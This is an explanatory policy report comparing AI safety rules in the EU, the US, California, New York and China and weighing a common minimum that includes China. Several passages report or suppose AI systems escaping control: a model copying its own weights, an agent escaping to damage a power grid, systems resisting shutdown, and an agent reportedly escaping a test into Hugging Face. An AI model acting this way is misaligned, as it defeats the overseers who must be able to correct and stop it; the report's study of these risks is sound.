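# Common AI safety rules across countries, and China's role in negotiating them

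## What harmonising AI safety rules means

Harmonising AI safety rules means making different countries' rules for advanced AI the same, or close enough that a developer who meets one country's rules also meets the others'. These rules include requirements to test models for dangerous abilities before release, report serious accidents and protect model files from theft. Governments write them separately, at different speeds and with different aims, and no treaty commits both the United States and China to a common set. Those two countries matter most to any agreement. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

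### Why national rules fall short

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A company can keep that file on its own servers and sell access over the internet to customers anywhere. It can also publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, including by training it not to refuse requests, and the company cannot recall the copies. A competitor abroad who never sees the file can still imitate the model by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. All three routes work across borders. Speakers at a Brookings dialogue in July 2026 noted that several firms were mixing American and Chinese models, or turning to Chinese ones where American ones were harder to get or too expensive, according to Tanner and colleagues.

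Suppose country A requires its developers to test for dangerous abilities and block the worst uses, and country B does not. Fraudsters in either country can then use B's models to target people in A. A's regulator can fine companies that do business in A and ban services there, but it has little power over a foreign developer with no office in A, and almost none over a model file that thousands of people have already copied. People in A therefore bear part of the risk from B's weaker rules, even though they can't vote in B.

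This argument is the starting point of the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese writing group with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge. It says national measures "struggle to impose effective constraints, yet no nation can remain unaffected". The case for common rules rests mainly on how models spread across borders, and the report's figures are weaker support. The EU's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 attacks in the year to June 2024, but that count includes cyberattacks of every kind, with or without AI, and only 322 of them (about 3%) hit more than one member state. Documented AI incidents rose from roughly 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, partly because of wider use and closer attention.

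The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, describes a precedent from public health in *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* Several countries had a smallpox vaccine in the 19th century, but travellers kept bringing the disease back. Governments agreed on a coordinated programme in the World Health Organization in the late 1950s, and in 1980 the organisation announced that smallpox was gone. AI rules are somewhat harder to coordinate, because no government stood to gain from keeping smallpox, whereas a government may fear that strict AI rules will let a rival take the lead. Each government may then relax its own rules. Economists call this a race to the bottom, and the EU's delegate warned against one at the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026.

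Countries need common rules only for safeguards whose absence in one place endangers people in another. If a town council's use of software to sort job applications harms anyone, it harms local people, and local law can deal with it. The OECD accepts that differing preferences and conditions justify some differences between national rules.

Developers also complain about the cost of divergent rules. The OECD divides the burden on traders into finding out what each country requires, adapting the product, and proving compliance to each authority in turn. For AI, even finding out the requirements is hard. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report from a Montreal research centre, describes firms that do not know which principles, frameworks and standards they should follow, or whom to hire to check that they do. Proving compliance may be harder still. Some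 jurisdictions stress thresholds of dangerous ability, while others stress control over access to the model or human oversight. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to reusing one body of safety evidence across countries. The total cost is uncertain. In finance, a survey by accountancy and business groups put the burden of divergent regulation at 5 to 10% of institutions' annual turnover, but this figure reflects the institutions' own perceptions, and they have an interest in a high one.

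The two problems need different solutions. Identical rules would cut developers' costs even if the rules were too weak to protect anyone. A strict minimum standard would reduce the danger even if each country added different rules of its own, but developers would still have to fill in several sets of forms. Companies and safety researchers can therefore both ask for "harmonisation" while wanting quite different agreements.

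### Laws, standards and promises

In this report, a guardrail is any technical or legal measure meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs and a legal duty to report accidents. Guardrails differ in how they are enforced.

Faveri and colleagues call laws and regulations hard law, because they are binding and a state can punish those who break them. Soft law is everything else, including standards, codes of conduct, certificates and statements of principle. A standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out, for repeated use, how to make, do or measure something. Under the definition the OECD takes from world trade law, compliance with a standard is not mandatory. It can become mandatory when a statute refers to the standard, and a committee of engineers may then have decided much of what the law requires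 in practice.

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or government that carries no legal penalty if broken. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. The report is a scientific review with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. According to the report, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger.

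"Frontier AI", the usual target of these measures, has no single definition. Bengio and colleagues use it for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also includes the most capable models in specialised domains, and the agents and robots that people build on all these models. A leading model for designing proteins would count under the second definition but probably not under the first. The World Internet Conference report sets no threshold for training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which some rules use to decide which models they cover. A definition based on ability stays current as the technology changes, but it gives regulators no simple number to check, and two governments could agree to the same wording and apply it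 to different models. This report uses "frontier AI" in the narrower sense, to mean the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Four ways for rules to fit together

The strictest form is harmonisation proper, in which jurisdictions have identical rules. The OECD defines it as the adoption of joint rules by two or more jurisdictions. In the European Union, for example, one regulation sets the technical requirements for approving new car models in every member state. Practice can still differ between states because national authorities enforce the regulation.

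Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules and accepts the other's approvals or tests. Australia and New Zealand do this for most goods, so a product that can lawfully be sold in one country can generally be sold in the other. Few countries go this far. Most recognition agreements cover only testing, so a laboratory in one country may certify a product against the other country's rules. The OECD finds that these agreements are costly to negotiate and maintain, and that they work only where the rules are already similar and the regulators trust each other.

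Interoperability asks for less. The rules stay different but share definitions, formats and methods, so that evidence made for one regulator is usable by another. Chemical safety is the standard example. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, a company tests a chemical once by agreed methods, and authorities in other participating countries accept the data while making their own decisions about the chemical. The OECD puts the savings at more than €309 million a year. (It classes the system as a kind of recognition, confined to data. Usage is loose throughout this field, and Faveri and colleagues apply "interoperability" to nearly every way of simplifying the landscape.)

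A common minimum is a standard that every party meets and any party may exceed. Civil aviation has such minimums. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states must accept one another's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements for issuing them equal or exceed the international minimum standards. China and the United States both belong to the convention.

One example of the differences is a duty to test, before a model's release, whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon.

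| Form | The rule on testing | What a developer does to release in both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | One text, one test, one pass mark | Tests once and meets one rule |
| Mutual recognition | Two rules; each regulator accepts the other's approval | Obtains approval in either country |
| Interoperability | Two rules with shared definitions and test methods | Tests once and sends the results to two regulators, who may decide differently |
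| Common minimum | Two rules, neither below the agreed floor | Meets the floor and any stricter local demand, perhaps with separate tests |

Of the four, only a common minimum guarantees a level of protection by its nature. Identical rules do so if the shared rule is a good one. Interoperability does not strengthen weak rules, and mutual recognition can lower a country's protection if its partner is lax.

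According to the OECD, the drawbacks of full harmonisation include lost sovereignty, a poor fit with local conditions and less room to experiment. Less room to experiment is a serious drawback for AI, because Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough on more capable systems. If every country adopts the same mistaken rule, none can learn from a country that tried something different.

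The OECD also observes that regulatory agreements are easier to reach between a large economy and a small one, where one side makes the rules and the other adopts them, than between economies of similar size. This is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China. For economies of similar size, the OECD suggests an international instrument that belongs to neither side, which is one reason standards bodies and the UN often come up in this debate.

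### Who writes the rules

Tanner and colleagues describe most of the following bodies as they stood in the summer of 2026.

- National governments pass laws, enforce them on their own territory and decide which agreements to join.
- The European Union makes law for its 27 member states, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical standards to support its AI Act.
- AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models, often by agreement with the developers.
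- ISO and the IEC, two standards organisations in Geneva with national members, publish voluntary international standards, including joint ones on AI.
- The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issues political declarations and began the Hiroshima AI Process, which gives companies a common framework for reporting how they manage risks.
- The United Nations runs a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts; its telecommunications agency, the ITU, works on methods for comparing models.
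- The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and India, produce declarations and voluntary promises.
- The World AI Cooperation Organization is a Chinese initiative with a planned seat in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026.

Only the first two on the list can make binding law themselves. The others depend on governments to adopt what they produce, or on companies to follow it. Governments do call for common rules when the political will exists. In June 2026 the G7's leaders urged a move from isolated national regulation towards a harmonised framework, but this was for the safety of children online.

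### Where the views part

There are four competing views on what to do next. Some people want a common minimum set of rules that includes China, arguing that leaving out one of the two leading AI powers would leave much of the danger in place. Others would start with allies, whose similar laws and mutual trust make agreement quicker, and bring in China later, if at all. China's own programme, much of which is presented in the World Internet Conference's 2025 report, puts the UN at the centre, calls for all countries to have equal access to the technology and opposes export controls. The new organisation in Shanghai is part of this programme. A fourth group opposes any common binding rules because they may slow innovation, require countries to give up sovereignty or restrain only the countries that keep their word.

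Governments do not always hold to one of these. A government can reject global rules and still want a narrow understanding with its main rival. In November 2026, President Donald Trump rejected global AI regulation while President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

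The views differ on five questions of fact and judgement. One is whether safety tests can be made comparable, so that a result from Shanghai means the same thing in London. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that methods now vary so much that outsiders struggle to reproduce or verify the results. Without comparable tests, mutual recognition and a measurable minimum standard have little basis. Another question is whether China requires of its own developers what it recommends to the world. The specialists at the Brookings dialogue disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers yet take catastrophic risks seriously.

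It is also unclear whether summits have changed what governments and companies do or only what they sign, and the same doubt applies to direct talks between Washington and Beijing. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi's meeting in Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for a line for warning of AI incidents. Supporters can call that a start, while sceptics can question whether either side gave anything up.

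The last question is how one party could verify that another keeps its word without learning its commercial or military secrets. Verification is hardest for a common minimum that includes China, because rivals, unlike allies, cannot rely on trust. Few governments have the groundwork in place even at home. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report examined public information on 24 countries and found that most had done more to set up institutions than to develop ways of evaluating models or verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

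## The guardrails at issue and how national rules differ

To share rules for advanced AI, governments would need to agree on eight issues: which models the rules cover, how developers test a model before release, what they publish about their safety practices, when they report accidents, how they protect model weights, how they label AI-generated content, what control people keep over AI systems, and who can order a model off the market. The European Union, two American states and China already have official rules on most of these. Some of the differences are in dates and numbers, which negotiators could align fairly easily, but the rules also differ in what each government is trying to prevent.

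### The main laws and orders

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Chinese and American developers that sell in Europe therefore have the same duties as European ones. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

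The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) turns these short duties into detailed steps. Signing is voluntary. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A company that declines, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the Act. It may also face more requests for information and access to its models, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

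The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

On 27 July 2026, a week before those powers began, an EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review reported. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

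The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most capable models early, and it states that it does not create a compulsory licence.

Two states go further. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In general, only an act of Congress could override these laws, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese, European and American rules.

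China regulates generative AI mainly through the Interim Measures that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued in August 2023. Providers of publicly available services that can influence opinion or mobilise people must register their models with the regulator, a step often called filing, and pass a security assessment before launch. A technical standard from April 2025 sets out what the assessment should cover, and guidelines from September 2025 describe how providers should handle emergencies, but both are formally advisory. The Cybersecurity Law is binding, and an October 2025 amendment added language on monitoring, assessing and overseeing AI risks.

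Other countries fall between these approaches. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of the largest models. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on companies' cooperation and sets no fines. Britain has no general AI law, and its AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share.

The main rules compare as follows in December 2026. "Code" marks a duty that the EU's Code of Practice spells out for its signatories.

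| Safeguard | European Union | US federal order | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above a classified level of cyber ability | In California, developers with a model of at least 10²⁶ FLOP; New York's law is similar | Public generative AI services able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
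| Testing before release | Code: evaluations, with a report due by market launch | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Published summary of risk assessments, no fixed tests | Compulsory security assessment and registration |
| Safety framework | Code: required, with a published summary where necessary | None | Required, public and binding on large developers | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | Code: 2 to 15 days | None | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; New York: 72 hours | Required; guidelines set four levels of severity |
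| Security of weights | Code: protection against insiders and non-state attackers | Safeguards for models that developers share with the government | Large developers publish their practices and must follow them | Guidelines cover tampering and hidden backdoors |
| Labelling | Notices for chatbots and deepfakes, plus machine-readable marks | None | Outside these two laws | Visible labels and hidden marks |
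| Human oversight | Duty for high-risk systems from December 2027 | None | Large developers assess the risk that models evade control | A principle in advisory guidance |
| Power to restrict | The Commission may have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None | Fines, with no shutdown requirement | Launch depends on passing the assessment |

### Which models the rules cover

A coverage rule limits the heaviest duties to the few models that could do great harm. The EU and California both identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP).

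Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model above this threshold can try to show that it lacks dangerous capabilities, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold as training methods and hardware improve.

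California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. The state reserves its stricter duties for "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A small company with one very expensive model avoids these duties, although its model could be as dangerous as a large developer's. The legislature seems to have considered this line provisional, since the findings in *California SB 53* (2025) accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

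China's Interim Measures apply based on a model's audience, regardless of computation. A small chatbot with a large audience may be covered, while a far larger model that stays inside a laboratory is not. The American executive order instead applies based on a model's ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models count, using a benchmark of their skill at cyber operations. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

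Rules also differ on when they begin to apply. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. California monitors companies' internal use of models more closely. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. An international rule that began only at release would not cover an accident during internal use before then.

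### Testing before release

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, while they can still add protections or hold the model back. The EU's Code is the most detailed on this point. A signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the day a model goes on the market. The report explains how the developer ran and scored each test and compares the results with human performance where that makes sense. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that outsiders can interpret the scores themselves.

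Signatories should normally also bring in independent evaluators. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. Developers must generally update the report for their most capable models every six months.

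The developer does not need the AI Office's permission to launch. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. China requires providers to pass an assessment before launch, but on different subjects. Under the Interim Measures, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. The 2025 standard divides these aims into 31 categories of risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese measures mainly address harmful content and security problems, and recommend adding compulsory tests for catastrophic risks.

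A developer that passes in the EU or China could therefore have little evidence relevant to the other's rules. European evidence about biological weapons would not show Chinese regulators how a model answers political questions, and passing China's tests would leave most of the Commission's questions about weapons unanswered. Even where two regulators ask about the same danger, they would also need comparable test methods.

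California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required extensive tests before launch and a way to shut models down. The governor vetoed it over fears for the state's competitiveness, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 instead lets developers choose their own tests. Before releasing a model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, with the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

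The 30 days of access in US Executive Order 14409 are a maximum, and they end on the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public release may come later. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't mention testing directly, and that the only purpose it gives for the access is deciding whether a model qualifies. Federal testing is done under separate agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the two schemes would connect.

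### Published safety frameworks

A published framework lets outsiders hold a developer to its earlier statements. California requires large developers to publish how they assess their models' dangerous abilities, what precautions they take when a model passes a threshold, and how they secure unreleased weights. Developers must review their frameworks every year, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million each time they violate them. New York's law requires more detail, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

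This approach is weak because the state mostly enforces whatever the company chose to write, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one. Companies can also drop their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems, according to Zhang and colleagues. Competition can push companies, like governments, to lower their standards. A rule that binds all the leading developers would make that less likely, which is one reason to want a common framework rather than a collection of private ones.

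The EU's Code specifies more of what a framework must contain. Signatories must define risk levels by measurable abilities, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might go beyond it, which gives authorities some warning. No binding Chinese rule requires a framework of this kind, though some Chinese institutions have written voluntary ones.

### Accidents and stolen weights

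Incident reports help authorities limit the damage and help other developers fix the same fault. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets deadlines. A signatory has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

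The first report can be incomplete. It covers the date, the harm, the chain of events, the model and what the developer has done or recommends. The developer then provides updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with an analysis of causes is due within 60 days of resolution.

California usually gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident after discovering it. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

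The definitions of an incident matter as much as the deadlines. Under the Code, the theft of a model's weights is a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody has yet been harmed, and the developer has five days to report it. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, California's list covers unauthorised access to weights only when it leads to death or injury. But a warning is most useful before anyone uses the stolen weights, and other countries have as much reason to want it as the country where the theft took place.

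Protecting a powerful model's weights is meant to stop criminals, rivals or hostile states from obtaining the model and removing its safeguards. The Code requires signatories to name the attackers their security is designed to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. Insiders include the model itself, in case it tries to copy its own weights elsewhere. The minimum does not include hostile states, probably the most capable thieves, though signatories must consider other attackers they expect. California lets large developers set their own level of security and then holds them to it. China's emergency guidelines deal with related problems, such as tampering with a model or hiding a backdoor in it.

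These security rules do little once a company deliberately publishes a model's weights. Governments that want a common security standard would first have to decide whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels help people recognise fakes and know when they are talking to a machine. Labelling is probably where European and Chinese rules are most alike. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are not human. Deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio generated or altered with AI) need a label, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks, according to the European Commission (2026). More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on how to do it.

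China adopted labelling measures in 2025 that also combine a visible label with a hidden mark in the file. Two governments with very different politics therefore have similar technical requirements, and a shared format for the hidden mark would let a platform in one country recognise an AI-generated video made in the other. Labels have limited safety benefits because they do little against weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and people who intend to deceive have a reason to remove them.

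### Human control and the power to stop a model

Human oversight means that a person can understand, correct or halt what an AI system does. The EU's most specific oversight duty applies to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed it with the rest of the high-risk chapter, so an employer who uses AI to rank job applicants will not have to meet it until December 2027. For the most capable models, the Code lists loss of control as one of four main risks to assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. California's law covers models that evade the control of their developers or users. A 2025 update to China's official but advisory AI Safety Governance Framework added preventing loss of control as a principle.

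Someone needs the authority to take a model out of use if oversight fails. Article 93 in the European Commission's text allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider commits to adequate fixes, it can make those commitments binding instead. Officials describe technical talks as their "first tool of choice" and fines or recalls as a later step.

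It is uncertain whether the EU AI Office can use its stronger powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget too small for its work and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

Chinese regulators can act earlier, because a public service must pass an assessment before it launches. They have also acted quickly after a launch. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security. Zhang and colleagues regard the episode as limited but real evidence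 of an AI agent departing from its user's intentions. The response also shows that Chinese officials treat unreliable autonomy as a practical problem, whatever they think of more distant dangers.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the federal Executive Order 14409 gives authorities comparable power over a model. American developers could therefore face a recall in Europe for a model that authorities at home could not take off the market under either measure.

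### One model and one accident

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters that its developer trains on 20 trillion tokens. Active parameters are the ones that the model uses for each token, since many large models leave the rest idle at any moment. A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is:

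6 × (2×10¹¹) × (2×10¹³) = 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP

This total is 2.4 times the EU's threshold, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks and, if it has signed the Code, deliver a Model Report by launch. The total is 24% of California's threshold, so SB 53 does not apply unless the developer has also trained a larger model that exceeds it. A model with 200 billion active parameters reaches the EU threshold after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens and California's after about 83 trillion.

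The calculation makes no difference to Chinese regulators, who would ask whether the public can use the model and whether it could influence opinion or mobilise people. If so, the provider must register it and pass the security assessment, as it would with a much smaller model. In the United States, the developer could ask the NSA whether the model's cyber capabilities qualify it as a "covered frontier model", or decline to take part.

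Suppose the developer trains the same design on 100 trillion tokens. The total rises to 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, above both thresholds. The company is large, has signed the Code and sells in all these markets. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, it learns that an agent running on the model has escaped its operator's control and permanently damaged the control systems of an electricity network. A hospital patient has died in the blackout.

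| Rule | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|
| California, if more lives are in imminent danger | Tuesday 2 March, noon |
| EU Code, for the damage to the network | Wednesday 3 March |
| New York | Thursday 4 March, noon |
| EU Code, if there had been a death but no damage to infrastructure | Thursday 11 March |
| California, if the danger has passed | Tuesday 16 March |
| US executive order | No duty to report |
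| China | Report required; guidelines grade the incident by severity |

China's general cybersecurity rules give only hours to report serious incidents, but that duty falls on the operator of the affected network, which in this case would first be the electricity company.

If the smaller model had caused the same accident, the European deadline would still be Wednesday, but neither Californian deadline would apply. The cause also matters in California. If a criminal had used the larger model to attack the network and one person had died, the European deadline would still be Wednesday, but California would probably count the event only if the harm were catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues take that to mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

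### Differences of form and of purpose

Many of these rules differ in form. Governments could agree on one method for counting training computation and still keep separate thresholds. They could accept one incident form with the details that the Code already lists, which a developer could send to all of them by the earliest deadline. They could also share formats for test reports and for the hidden marks in AI-generated files. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might shape expectations outside Europe, and parts of it could serve as a template even for governments that reject EU law.

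It is harder to say whether the choice between binding and voluntary rules is a matter of form. Even if an American developer completed the European report, the US government would still have no power to require it. The executive order presents this restraint as a policy, on the grounds that heavy regulation would stifle innovation, and better reporting would not change that view.

National rules differ most in their purpose. China's binding rules on generative AI put control of information first, including political content, according to several studies cited by Zhang and colleagues. California and New York concentrate on catastrophes. The EU's Act covers catastrophic risks but also protects fundamental rights, and the US federal order is mainly about cybersecurity and America's technological lead. These differences are easy to miss when the rules use similar words. A European evaluation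 for "harmful manipulation" tests whether a model could be used to manipulate people, while a Chinese assessment checks whether the model's own answers are politically acceptable. A shared test would not satisfy both regulators, and many democracies would refuse to help enforce the Chinese requirement.

But an agreement does not need to cover every purpose. China could keep its content rules at home and still join others in testing AI systems for weapons and loss-of-control risks, since its AI Safety Governance Framework already lists both. The framework does not bind developers, so China would have to add a legal duty to test.

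Cyberattacks may be the easiest place to begin, because European, Californian, US federal and Chinese documents all treat them as a risk. A Chinese government-affiliated institute has tested 15 code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two of them high risk. The US benchmark for the same kind of ability is classified, so Chinese officials cannot compare their results with it.

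## The case for a common minimum that includes China

People who want China included in a common minimum argue that some AI harms would affect both China and the United States, wherever they began. Many of the scientists who make this argument meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), an unofficial series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, they declared that the leading AI countries have "a particular responsibility for coordination" and named the United States and China first, according to the text published in Beijing by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026).

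### Harms that cross borders

The London signatories consider cyberattacks the most urgent danger. They expect people with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. That forecast runs until April 2027, so it is too early to judge. They worry about attacks on hospitals, water supplies, power grids and air traffic control. An attacker in a third country can strike the United States or China, and neither government benefits when criminals can shut down a hospital.

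An engineered pathogen would spread with travellers, as smallpox did. According to the London statement, the best AI systems went in two years from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at laboratory troubleshooting and writing experimental protocols. But the signatories say that mid-2025 models could help non-experts with only some of the steps in practical work. One of their remedies is for companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. This depends heavily on a common rule, because a customer refused by one company can try another in a country that requires no checks.

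The third danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and people cannot stop it. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the UN's scientific panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control and reported that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. No system has yet escaped control on a scale that threatens a whole country, so this part of the case rests more on reasoning than on experience. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, still calls loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk. In a July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, he warned that AI might begin to improve itself without human engineers, and that nobody could then know how capable it would become.

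### What a minimum without China would miss

China produced 24.2% of the world's notable AI models in 2024, according to the International AI Safety Report (cited in Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.

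If the United States and its allies required their developers to keep knowledge of dangerous pathogens out of their models, but China did not, anyone might be able to download a Chinese model with that knowledge within a year. The allied rule would delay its spread by some months, leaving time to improve vaccines and DNA screening, but would not prevent it. China's participation alone would not be enough, since a capable developer in any other country outside the agreement could also release such a model.

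A minimum without China would also be harder to defend at home. In October 2025, campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. The American Enterprise Institute replied that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Developers can use the same argument against much milder rules, such as a few weeks of compulsory testing. The argument is much weaker if Chinese developers face the same delay and Americans believe they comply.

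Excluding China could also deprive other countries of some help in an emergency. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Xiao writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that defenders contained the agent with the help of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

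### What the scientists have proposed

Four scientists started IDAIS in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the most concrete outline of a common minimum. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories listed five things that no AI system should do:

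- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or ability, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. Each country would write its own law to a shared standard. International auditors would check the law, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets for its AI.

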